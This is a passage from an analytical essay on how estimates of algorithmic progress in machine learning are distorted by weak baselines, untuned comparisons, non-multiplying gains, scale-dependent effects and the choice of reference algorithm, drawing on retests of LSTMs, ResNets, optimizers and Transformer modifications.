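The LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads text one token at a time, was a standard design for language models before the Transformer. By 2016, researchers had published better results with newer designs of the same general kind. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the LSTM with two of these: the Recurrent Highway Network and a design that an automated search had produced. They gave all three the same number of parameters and the same automatic tuner. It adjusted the learning rate, the weight decay and several kinds of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it does not memorize the text. These are the perplexities on a small standard dataset, Penn Treebank, for models with about 24 million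 parameters:

| Design | Published perplexity | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 (2014) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 (2016) | 62.2 |
| Design from automated search | 64.0 (2016) | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as larger than the noise between runs. They think the Recurrent Highway Network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly. The LSTM also led on a second dataset and roughly tied with the Recurrent Highway Network on a third.

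Part of the LSTM's 20-point improvement was not achievable in 2014, because the tuned version used techniques published later. Removing shared embeddings, which use one table of word representations for both input and output, raised the tuned model's perplexity from 58.3 to 63.2. Removing variational dropout instead raised it to 64.5. Melis and colleagues did not remove both at once, but if the two effects add, they account for about 11 of the 20 points. The other 9 would then come from tuning and smaller design changes. These are all differences in perplexity at a fixed model size, so converting them to a waste factor requires knowing how the LSTM's perplexity fell with compute.

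A level-based dataset would list the LSTM at 78.4 in 2014 and 58.3 in 2017, and a regression would attribute the whole difference to the passage of time. But the LSTM's recovery did not last. Developers moved to the Transformer, which later experiments found to be several times more efficient than an LSTM with settings based largely on those of Melis and colleagues.

Image classifiers show a similar pattern. ResNet-50 was still a common baseline in 2021, when Wightman, Touvron and Jégou retrained it in *ResNet strikes back* without changing the network. Its accuracy on ImageNet, counting only the first guess, rose to 80.4%, from 75.3% with the original recipe and 76.1% with a widely used later version. The standard deviation between runs with different random starting points was only about 0.1 points, so chance does not explain the difference.

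That best result took 600 epochs instead of the original 90, so it is weak evidence that the original recipe wasted compute. A shorter recipe is better evidence. It reached 78.1% in 100 epochs, using training images of 160 × 160 pixels instead of 224 × 224. Compute per image in such a network is roughly proportional to the number of pixels, so this run needed about 57% of the original's compute and still gave better accuracy. By 2021 standards, then, the original recipe used at least about 1.8 times as much compute as it needed. It may have been much less wasteful by the standards of 2015, because the new recipe relied on later inventions, including an optimizer for large batches and ways of blending two photographs into one training image.

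Wightman and colleagues also applied their longest recipe to other networks. The accuracy of ResNet-152, from the same family as ResNet-50, rose from 78.3% to 82.0%, while that of EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, stayed at about 77%. Good original training of the newer network would explain this difference. But Wightman and colleagues designed the recipe for ResNet-50 and did not adapt it to the other networks, so part of the difference may arise because the recipe suited EfficientNet-B0 less well.

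The third case concerns optimizers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies one learning rate to all parameters, while Adam, on which AdamW is based, adapts the step for each parameter. Researchers had long regarded SGD as nearly useless for training Transformers on text. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens. They tuned the learning rate and momentum (how much of each step carries over into the next) for both optimizers. With 64 text sequences per training step, SGD reached a perplexity of 30.8 and Adam reached 28.8 (lower is better). With 1,024 sequences per step, SGD reached 65.9 and Adam reached 29.4.

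All these runs used the same amount of text, so those with larger batches had only a sixteenth as many steps, and SGD makes slow progress per step. With small batches and long training, SGD outperformed Adam even on a model with one billion parameters. But small batches are impractical for large models because developers cannot spread the work efficiently over many chips, and Srećković and colleagues still call SGD highly inefficient for realistic training. Training compute in FLOP does not reflect this problem, since processing the same text takes about the same number of operations at any batch size. A comparison at a large batch size would therefore make Adam appear to save a huge amount of compute, when much of its practical advantage is that it allows training in parallel.

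This is the clearest example of neglected tuning among the three cases, because momentum and small batches were familiar before the Transformer existed. But it probably has little effect on level-based estimates. Developers of Transformer language models used Adam from the start, so few models in the record would have wasted compute this way.

### Whether better tuning counts as progress

One reply to this evidence is that learning how to train a model is itself algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines the term so that it includes a better learning-rate schedule as well as a new network design. Developers in 2012 did use the recorded compute, so anyone asking how much less compute training came to need in practice should take the measured gain, including whatever came from eliminating wasted compute.

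A forecaster has to be more careful, because the waste figure cannot fall below 1. In the example with waste figures of 3 and 1.2, better training contributed 2.5x of the 44x and can contribute at most another 1.2x. If the true gain of 17.6x were repeated over the next seven years and the remaining waste disappeared, the total would be 21x, about half the 44x that a simple extrapolation gives.

A discovery such as variational dropout lowers the minimum compute that any team needs, while more careful tuning only brings a team's actual compute closer to that minimum. Tuning also uses compute. Melis and colleagues needed about 1,500 trial runs to find good settings for one LSTM, and level-based estimates usually count only the final run. A team in 2014 might have known every technique it needed but lacked the compute for the search. Hernandez and Brown note that some improvements widen the range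 of settings that work. Such an improvement may save most developers a great deal of compute without lowering the minimum.

Tuning affects estimates of how much each innovation contributed more than it affects estimates of the total gain. With their earlier training recipes, EfficientNet-B0 slightly outperformed ResNet-50 with about a tenth of the operations per image, which looks like a 10x advantage for the newer design. With the longest recipe from Wightman and colleagues, ResNet-50 reached 80.4% accuracy, and the smallest EfficientNet to match it needed about a quarter of the operations, an advantage of about 4x. That recipe favoured ResNet-50, so 4x may be too low, but some of the apparent 10x advantage clearly came from better training.

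Training both networks with the same recipe can still favor one of them. Wightman and colleagues prepared one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a Transformer of similar size that classifies images. ResNet-50 was more accurate under its own recipe (79.9% to 79.6%), and DeiT-S was more accurate under the other (80.4% to 79.2%). When each network uses its own recipe, DeiT-S leads by half a percentage point.

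*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that there should be little waste in language models since 2018, because everyone in the field knows that settings matter and developers have always kept them close to optimal. The one exception it gives is that a 2020 study led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on, until a 2022 study corrected the balance. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction improved efficiency by 3.7x at the compute levels of 2023, if developers had followed the earlier rule. The essay suggests that the error lasted because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

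That exception weakens the general argument. If a team in 2020 could have found the right balance, then waste grew with the size of training runs until 2022 and fell afterward. An estimate of progress covering only 2020 to 2022 would be too low, and one starting just before the 2022 correction would be too high.

### How Gundlach and colleagues tuned their LSTM

Gundlach and colleagues measure later improvements against an LSTM of a kind available in 2012, so their reassessment depends heavily on that one design. They took most of its settings from Melis and colleagues and retested some of them. One layer worked better than two. Dropout had helped on Penn Treebank, but it hurt performance on a large body of web text, where there is little risk of memorization. After they tuned the learning rate for both versions, a small LSTM had a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it.

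They used the same procedure to choose learning rates for LSTMs and Transformers. At each of 11 model sizes, they tried eight learning rates in short runs on 5% of the recommended amount of text, then fitted a curve to the results to estimate the best rate. From these estimates, they fitted a formula relating the best rate to model size. This guards against the most common kind of weak baseline, in which researchers tune only the new method. Their search was still much narrower than that of Melis and colleagues, who tuned six or seven settings together.

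Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could significantly narrow the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer, or even change how the gap grows with compute, and they cite the work on SGD as a precedent. In their own test, with the small batches and high momentum that Srećković and colleagues recommend, SGD needed only 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW. But Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up SGD training with batches larger than 128.

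Any remaining waste is more likely to be in the LSTM's training. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, while researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. At the easiest performance level they compared, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. If the LSTM used 2 times the compute it needed and the Transformer used 1.2 times (again assumed figures), the true gain would be 4.7x. A full search over settings at every size could test this for small models, but Gundlach and colleagues consider it computationally infeasible for much larger ones.

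## Retesting claimed improvements, singly and combined

Weak baselines affect a claim-based estimate at every step, not only through poor training of the oldest models. Researchers have rerun many published comparisons, first for single methods and more recently for combinations of methods and whole training recipes.

### What a fair test holds equal

To retest a claimed gain, researchers train the old and new methods on the same text and at the same model size, and put equal effort into tuning each method's settings. The tuning takes the most compute. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings that researchers should tune before they treat AdamW as a strong baseline, including the learning rate, its schedule, the weight decay and the batch size. Trying every combination of five values for each of nine settings would take almost two million training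 runs.

Wen and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the search by changing one setting at a time. They started near the settings that each optimizer's inventors recommended, tried a range of values for one setting, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They did this for each setting in turn and repeated the cycle until nothing improved. In one example, this lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. The procedure can miss a good combination if neither change helps without the other, but it was the same for every optimizer.

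They ran this full search in six situations, with models of up to about 500 million parameters. In six more, they retuned only the settings whose best values had changed with the size of the model or the amount of text. These were four settings for AdamW and only the learning rate for Muon, a newer optimizer. They then fitted formulas to the best values and used the formulas to predict good settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

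Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a training run, and the loss then falls quickly. According to *ARO* (2026), which tests optimizers on models with up to 8 billion parameters, researchers often measure how soon a new optimizer reaches a target loss, and let its learning rate fall earlier than AdamW's. This can exaggerate the speedup even if the optimizers are ranked correctly. *ARO* also reports unrealistically large speedups in tests that store the model's parameters at low precision to save memory.

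Wen and colleagues compared only finished runs. For each model size, they trained AdamW to completion on several amounts of text, D, and fitted a curve to the final losses:

L = a × D⁻ᵇ + c

If another optimizer finishes with a given loss after D tokens, solving this equation for that loss gives the number of tokens AdamW would have needed. The speedup is AdamW's token count divided by D, so an optimizer that needs 10 billion tokens where AdamW needs 13 billion has a speedup of 1.3x.

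Training the same model several times shows how much its results vary by chance, since the random starting values and the order of the text both affect them. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the same baseline three times. Its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points, so they treat any claimed gain below about half a point as possible noise. False positives become more likely as researchers make more comparisons. If they test 19 useless changes at the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 62% chance that at least one will appear to make a difference.

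### Optimizers against a tuned AdamW

The optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested fell short of their inventors' claims by different amounts:

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Measured, up to 520 million parameters | Measured, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2x | about 1.3x | about 1.1x |
| SOAP | 1.4x | about 1.3x | about 1.1x |
| MARS | 2x | below 1.2x | – |
| Cautious AdamW | 2x | below 1.2x | – |
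| Sophia | 2x | no significant speedup | – |

The figure for MARS and Cautious AdamW is an average for all the optimizers that, like AdamW, adjust each parameter separately. Muon and SOAP use the matrix structure of a network's parameters, as did all the fastest optimizers. At 1.2 billion parameters, their remaining advantage did not make the models more capable. After the longest runs, AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten benchmarks and Muon 67.0%.

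SOAP's claimed speedup was the closest to the measured one, and its inventors were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately. Sophia's inventors had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text. AdamW works best at a much lower learning rate on poorly shuffled text than it can use on properly shuffled text, so their baseline was weak even though it was well tuned for their flawed setup.

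*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) seriously challenges the finding that the advantage shrinks with model size. With the paper's rules for adjusting settings as a network gets wider, Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer called Shampoo kept a speedup of about 1.4x over a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings at 1.2 billion parameters against a full search only for AdamW. Muon may have had worse settings there, which would have biased the retest against it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has used a variant of Muon to train its large Kimi K2 model. On a logarithmic scale, a 1.4x speedup is about half of the claimed 2x, and 1.1x is about a seventh.

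Careful retests can also disagree about which optimizer is best. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters, using about 30,000 GPU hours. At the largest size, MARS and another optimizer, AdEMAMix, beat Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues had found Muon faster than MARS. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, arguing that small batches favour MARS. They used at least 400,000 tokens per step, while Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with about 20,000 or 100,000. But in Semenov and colleagues' experiments, MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and came second with batches of a million tokens, which fits this explanation poorly. The learning rate is a more likely cause, since Wen and colleagues set it several times higher in their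 comparable experiments.

Wen and colleagues found that SOAP's advantage grew as they trained on more text, while Semenov and colleagues found that AdamW eventually overtook it. Semenov and colleagues also tried to reproduce the conditions in which SOAP's inventors had beaten AdamW, using a model with 583 million parameters. Following popular training software, the inventors had let the learning rate fall only to 10% of its peak, used very little weight decay and added an extra term to the loss. When Semenov and colleagues let the learning rate fall to 1%, raised the weight decay to 0.1 and dropped the extra term, AdamW came out ahead. The inventors had therefore left some of their baseline's settings at poor values, even though Wen and colleagues credit them with tuning it.

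In the AlgoPerf competition, neutral organisers ran the comparisons. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on 18 entries from 10 teams. The organisers used identical hardware and measured how long each entry took to reach a target on eight tasks, including image classification, speech recognition and translation. Each team specified in advance a range of settings, the same for every task. The organisers drew five combinations from that range and kept the fastest time. They did this five times and took the median of the results. They also ran modified versions of some tasks, and an entry that failed on a modified version lost its score on the original.

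The winning entry, based on Shampoo, took about 28% less time than a tuned baseline, a speedup of about 1.4x. It was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry. In a second contest, in which any tuning counted towards the training time, only one entry beat the baseline, taking about 8% less time. These results measure something slightly different from Wen and colleagues' study. With only five trials, an optimizer that is easy to tune can beat one that would be faster after a long search. AlgoPerf also measures time rather than FLOP, so its speedups are not strictly compute-equivalent gains.

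### Changes to the Transformer

Retests of network designs began earlier. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) put more than 40 proposed changes into the same software and compared them with a Transformer of 223 million parameters. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that did mostly were small, added parameters or slowed training, or had been developed in the same software. SwiGLU, a change to a function inside each layer, clearly helped. It lowered the loss early in training from 2.182 to 2.127, and the standard deviation between baseline runs was only 0.005.

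Narang and colleagues kept the training settings almost unchanged, which may have handicapped the new designs. To test this, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. Only two improved on its original result. The best lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. This single case study can't rule out that tuning would have made other designs competitive. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct, so programming errors are unlikely to be a general explanation for the new designs' poor results.

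Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer modifications and models of 1.2 and 3 billion parameters. They count 20 methods, including the baseline. At 1.2 billion parameters, 6 of the 19 modifications scored better than the baseline by more than the expected noise, 6 scored worse, and 7 were indistinguishable from it. Only the improvements from Softpick and HybridNorm remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. HybridNorm failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

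Even the evidence for Softpick is weaker than this suggests. The correction relied on a noise estimate from three baseline runs. In a more direct test, with three runs of each method, a difference as large as Softpick's would arise by chance about 0.5% of the time. Multiplying by 19 to correct for the number of comparisons gives about 10%, above the usual 5% threshold.

The results were more favourable at 3 billion parameters, where all seven of the promising modifications that finished training beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues trained that baseline only once, so an unlucky run would have made all seven look better than they were. But the smallest of these gains is more than four times the standard deviation at 1.2 billion parameters. Several modifications may therefore offer small but real gains that single runs at the smaller size were too noisy to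 detect.

Zhao and colleagues also did not tune the settings for each method. Their version of HyperConnections, which changes how layers pass signals to one another, lacked part of the original design because their software couldn't support it. It scored two points below the baseline, but this is weak evidence about the original, which its inventors recommend for much larger models.

When a retest finds no difference, the claimed improvement may not be real, or the test may not be sensitive enough to detect it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of network designs with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Careful tuning raised two of the newer designs above their published scores, and most differences between designs on ordinary benchmarks then disappeared. Smaller experiments with artificial training text still revealed differences in what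 the designs could learn.

### How small exaggerations compound

Small overstatements in individual papers compound when their claimed gains are combined. Suppose ten papers each claim a gain of 1.2x, but the true gain from each method is only 1.05x. Each paper overstates its gain by about 14%, far less than the error that a bad learning rate can cause. Over ten papers, the claimed gains multiply to 6.2x and the true ones to 1.6x.

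| Number of gains | Claimed total at 1.2x each | True total at 1.05x each | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5x | 1.3x | 1.9x |
| 10 | 6.2x | 1.6x | 3.8x |
| 20 | 38x | 2.7x | 14x |

If the ten papers appeared over five years, their claims would imply a gain of 1.44x a year, while the true figures would imply 1.10x. At the true rate, the required compute would halve about every seven years instead of every 23 months.

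Errors in both directions would partly cancel, but this is unlikely because researchers have little reason to publish a new method that appears worse than the baseline. If a hundred useless methods have measured gains scattered around 1x because of noise, and only those above 1x are published, the product of the published gains rises with every paper even though nothing has improved. Tuning the baseline and the new method equally doesn't solve this problem, so researchers also need to repeat their runs and retest the methods that did well the first time.

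### Why separate gains do not multiply

Even if each gain is measured accurately, combining them may give the wrong total. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, adjusted the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Using an older activation function multiplied the compute needed by 1.17, using an older way of representing word order multiplied it by 1.44, and moving the step that rescales the network's signals to its older position multiplied it by 1.87. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

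The separate gains from the four components that developers changed after 2017 multiply to 3.55x. But when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all four at once, the model needed only 1.33x as much compute. Including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer raises the product to 21.7x and the measured total to 7.9x. The product is about 2.7 times too high in both comparisons, so nearly all of the excess comes from the four later changes.

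These measured totals come from curves fitted to models of several sizes. Individual training runs instead give 2.7x for the four later changes and 5.9x for the whole step from the LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains still gives too large a total, but for the four later changes it could be too large by a factor of only 1.3.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Ford Model T engine would probably work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Someone who put old parts into a modern car one at a time would therefore overestimate how much each part had improved. Similarly, an old component may do more harm in a modern network than it did alongside components of its own time.

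The overestimate can also arise when researchers add new methods to an old model. Here are two hypothetical pairs of methods, A and B, with the units of compute needed to reach a set loss:

| Relationship between A and B | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable: either one cures the same fault | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Interdependent: neither helps without the other | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

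Suppose two methods together halve the compute a model needs, a 2x saving. If the methods are interchangeable, either one provides the full saving alone. Researchers who add each separately to the old model will measure 2x both times and overestimate the combined saving as 4x. If they instead remove each separately from the new model, they will measure no saving from either and underestimate the total as 1x. If the methods are interdependent, neither saves compute without the other, so removing each separately gives the 4x overestimate and adding each separately gives the 1x underestimate.

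Gundlach and colleagues mostly removed components from a modern model, so their result suggests that the components depend on each other. Inventors usually add a method to an existing model, so their gains overlap when several methods fix the same problem, such as unstable training. The 2.7x excess shows that the total gain needs to be measured separately, with all the methods in one model. Forecasters can't use it to discount published claims, because those gains usually come from adding methods rather than removing them.

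### Retraining whole recipes

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the total improvement from model designs and from datasets separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for training an open model and a public text dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and covered the network design, optimizer and training settings. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to filter a far larger scrape of the web. They used combinations of recipes and datasets to train models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, then tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

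At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data saved 12.0x in compute and better model recipes saved 3.7x. Over six years, those gains average about 1.5x a year from data and 1.2x from models. If they multiply, the total is 44x, or 1.9x a year. Patel and Han found little sign that the benefit of a better recipe depended on the dataset, since adding separate effects for recipe and data explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. That supports multiplying the gains, although the finding is about scores rather than compute.

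This method doesn't depend on what inventors claimed, but any waste in the 2019 recipe still counts towards the 3.7x. The choice of benchmarks may also favour the newer data. UltraFineWeb's classifier predicts which text will improve a model's performance, so the text it selects may help more on tests like these than in other uses.

Patel and Han warn that the balance could change at larger scales. A small model has little capacity and gains a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality than with repeated passes through a small, clean collection. Many improvements to models also make large training runs possible by preventing instability or reducing memory use, and a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP measures little of this benefit.

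*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a split similar to Patel and Han's from a different case. Nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The essay suggests that this 600x saving might consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 8x from data, 5x from better learning algorithms and 2.5x from more efficient use of the chips. These are rough guesses chosen to fit the total, so they only weakly support Patel and Han's split.

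### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, continuously retests claimed improvements. Entrants train a language model with about 124 million parameters on eight Nvidia H100 chips until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a fixed body of web text. An entry sets a record only if it beats the current record time, so entrants can't choose a weak baseline. Because each speedup is measured against the previous record, multiplying successive speedups gives the correct total.

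The contest measures time, which can fall without any change to the algorithm. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that in 2024 the speedrun improved by 9% just from an update to PyTorch, a standard software library. Over the whole contest, though, almost all of the saving came from using fewer operations, and other improvements contributed only about 1.1x.

The contest started from a modern reproduction of GPT-2, and the compute needed has since fallen by roughly 30x. That is about 1.6x a year over the seven years from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026, with data and model size held fixed. Spreading the same gain over only the two years of the contest would give more than 5x a year, but this would treat an outdated baseline as current, because early entrants could use many improvements that researchers had already found between 2019 and 2024.

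At 1.6x a year, compute requirements would fall by about 17x in six years, much more than the 3.7x that Patel and Han measured for model recipes. The speedrun includes an extra year of inventions, and its entrants optimize for one loss target at one model size, while a general recipe has to work more widely. Keller Jordan, the contest's founder, has said that some of the winning changes probably won't work in larger models, so the 1.6x may include tricks of little use elsewhere. It also leaves out better data and any improvement that helps only large models, so overall progress could be faster.

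### What the retests imply for each kind of estimate

A forecaster who has only a list of published gains can't correct it with a standard discount, because the share of a gain that holds up in retests varies by method. Muon kept between a seventh and half of its claimed gain on a logarithmic scale, Sophia kept almost nothing, and SwiGLU's advantage survived several tests. The defensible approach is to replace each claim with a retested figure and then train one model with all the methods together, since even accurate individual gains don't give a reliable total.

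Level-based estimates don't use these claims. An optimizer that really saves 1.1x contributes only 1.1x to them, even if its inventors claimed 2x. Retests can therefore change our view of which inventions produced the progress without changing the measured total.

The components that Gundlach and colleagues tested together reduce the compute needed by 7.9x, and published estimates for better data, better tokenization and mixture-of-experts designs raise this to about 76x. The rate that Ho and colleagues estimated implies 22,000x, which leaves a large gap to explain. Selection bias or waste in the oldest models could have inflated the larger figure. The smaller figure may also be too low, because it comes from models with only a few million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments suggest that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so small tests may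 miss much of the difference.

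## Choosing the reference algorithm and the compute scale

Careful tuning removes false gains from a comparison, but a true gain can still be much larger at one amount of compute than at another. Its size also depends on which older method researchers compare against. The largest training runs have grown more than a millionfold since 2012, so these two choices matter a great deal. For one series of models, they change the estimated rate of progress from 63% a year to zero.

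### Gains that grow with compute

The shape of Gundlach and colleagues' gain function, f(C), follows from the two methods' scaling curves. Suppose developers spend compute C on the old method, A, and K on the new method, B. The losses are

L_A = E + a × C^(−p)

L_B = E + b × K^(−q)

where E is the unpredictable part of the text, a and b set the height of each curve, and p and q set how steeply it falls. The compute-equivalent gain is C/K when the two losses are equal, which works out as

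C/K = (a/b)^(1/p) × K^(q/p − 1)

If p equals q, the last term is always 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, B's curve is steeper and the gain rises with compute. In an invented case with p = 0.06 and q = 0.08, the gain grows as the cube root of K, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes it ten times larger:

| Compute used by B | Compute A would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|
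| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 5x |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 50x |
| 10²³ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 500x |

A laboratory that tested B at 10¹⁷ FLOP would report 5x, and one that tested it at 10²³ FLOP would report 500x. Both estimates would be correct, and neither would rely on a weak baseline.

Gains can also shrink with scale, as the newer optimizers' advantage did in Wen and colleagues' tests. Forethought cites a study claiming that filtering low-quality text out of training data helps small training runs, but that with enough compute it is best to remove nothing.

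### Scaling up the LSTM and the Transformer

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argued that the most valuable methods need scale before the evidence from LSTMs appeared. Its example was DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that built a strong model with relatively little compute. The innovations that helped DeepSeek most, such as its mixture-of-experts design, work best in large models.

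Gundlach and colleagues (ICML 2026) measured the slopes directly. They trained an LSTM of the kind available in 2012, a modern Transformer, and a "retro" Transformer in which they reversed the four later changes. In the first version of the study, the Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 11.2 million. All the models were trained on the same web text, in sequences of 128 tokens.

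Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation. Stopping a run too early can make a method look worse than it is, but running it too long does no harm, because by then a larger model will have reached a lower loss with the same compute. The researchers took the lowest loss any model had reached at each amount of compute, subtracted 1.9 (their estimate of E), and fitted a power law to the points above 10¹⁶ FLOP.

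The modern and retro Transformers had nearly parallel curves, so the 1.33x between them should hold at larger scales. The gap between the optimizers SGD and AdamW also changed little. The LSTM's curve was clearly flatter than the Transformer's. In the first version, the Transformer's gain was 6.3x at a loss of 5.3, which it reached with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. At a loss of 4.4, which took about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain was 26x. (The latest version raises the first figure to 7.9x.)

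Retests on small models can therefore expose false gains, but they can also underestimate a method. A laboratory that tried the Transformer only at 10¹⁵ FLOP would have found a useful improvement, but little evidence of how much it would help in a model trained with a million times more compute.

### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divide additional compute between a larger model and more training text, and it required no new network design. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of it for a larger model. For a hundredfold increase in compute, their rule gives roughly 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much text. The 2022 correction, named after a model called Chinchilla, increases both tenfold.

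Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much extra compute the older rule requires instead of measuring it. They assumed that the 2022 scaling formula is correct, worked out the loss of a model built to Kaplan's proportions, and then solved for the compute that a well-proportioned model would need to match it. The two rules nearly agree at around 10²⁰ FLOP. Kaplan's rule makes the model too small below that point and too large above it, so the compute saved by the correction first shrinks and then grows as scale increases. The saving is 3.7x at the scale of the largest training runs of 2023 and nearly 10x at the scale of the largest in 2025.

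Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake to the experiments behind the rule. The models were small, the parameter counts left out the embedding table, and the learning rate warmup was the same length for every run. These ordinary faults produced a wrong slope, which the industry then extrapolated.

### Reconstructing the 22,000x

With these slopes, Gundlach and colleagues extended the LSTM's curve to the 2023 frontier, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, to estimate how much more compute an LSTM would have needed to match a modern model. The latest version of the study gives 3,360x for 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this comes from the switch to the Transformer and the correction of Kaplan's rule. The remaining factor of about 2.7x is the product of 1.33x from later changes to the Transformer and an assumed 2x from mixture-of-experts designs.

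Dividing 3,360x by 2.7 leaves about 1,260x for the two scale-dependent changes. If the correction of Kaplan's rule accounts for 3.7x of that, the switch to the Transformer accounts for about 340x. The correction affects only how the gain is split between the two changes. The total compares a well-proportioned LSTM with a well-proportioned Transformer, so it would be the same if nobody had ever followed Kaplan's rule.

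The first version gave a total of 6,930x, and Gundlach and colleagues' abstract on the conference website still does. The total fell by half between versions, even though the measured gain at the smallest scale rose from 6.3x to 7.9x. This suggests that the drop came from changes in the fitted slopes.

Anyone comparing these totals with Ho and colleagues' 22,000x should check the years behind each annual rate. At 2.83x a year, a saving of 22,000x takes 9.6 years, but Gundlach and colleagues spread their own total over eleven:

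| Total saving | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000x, Ho and colleagues | 9.6 years, as their rate implies | 2.83x |
| 22,000x, Ho and colleagues | 11 years, 2012–2023 | 2.5x |
| 3,360x, Gundlach and colleagues, latest version | 11 years, 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
| 6,930x, Gundlach and colleagues, first version | 11 years, 2012–2023 | 2.2x |
| 21,400x, Gundlach and colleagues, first version | 8 years, 2017–2025 | 3.5x |
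| 21,400x, Gundlach and colleagues, first version | 13 years, 2012–2025 | 2.2x |

The fair comparison is between annual rates of 2.1x and 2.5x, which mean that the required compute halves every 11 months and every nine months, respectively. In the last two rows, moving the starting date from 2012 to 2017 raises the annual rate from 2.2x to 3.5x. Either year is defensible, because the LSTM design was available in 2012 and still widely used in 2017.

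The reconstructed 3,360x falls short of 22,000x by a factor of 6.5. Better data and better tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens) could account for most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues estimate these at about 3x and 1.6x for small models, which would raise the total to about 16,000x. But better training data may improve general ability more than it lowers the loss on the standard test texts that Ho and colleagues used. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho doubts that the two rates can be compared directly. Ho regards the reconstruction as a plausible explanation of how a rate of several times a year could arise, which is a weaker claim than confirming the 22,000x.

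### One series of models, two rates of progress

Gundlach and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show that the rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. A developer builds a new model every year to the same design, a modern Transformer with mixture-of-experts layers. Nobody invents anything, but the developer uses 4.2 times as much compute each year, the historical growth rate at the frontier.

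If the developer measures each model against an LSTM, the compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year. Over five years, compute increases about 1,300-fold and the gain becomes 11.5 times as large. Against a dense Transformer, which uses its whole network for every token, the gain is 2x in both the first and fifth years, so its growth rate is zero.

The arithmetic behind both figures is correct, and a company that still had only LSTMs would fall further behind every year. But no company is in that position. A forecaster who takes the 63% to measure a flow of new ideas would expect it to continue even if compute stopped growing, when in fact it would stop immediately.

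An outdated reference algorithm therefore acts as a weak baseline for a whole field. Estimates of recent progress that use it include an improvement made years ago, and that improvement inflates them more each year as training runs grow. Tuning can't fix this, because even a perfectly tuned LSTM improves more slowly with compute than a transformer.

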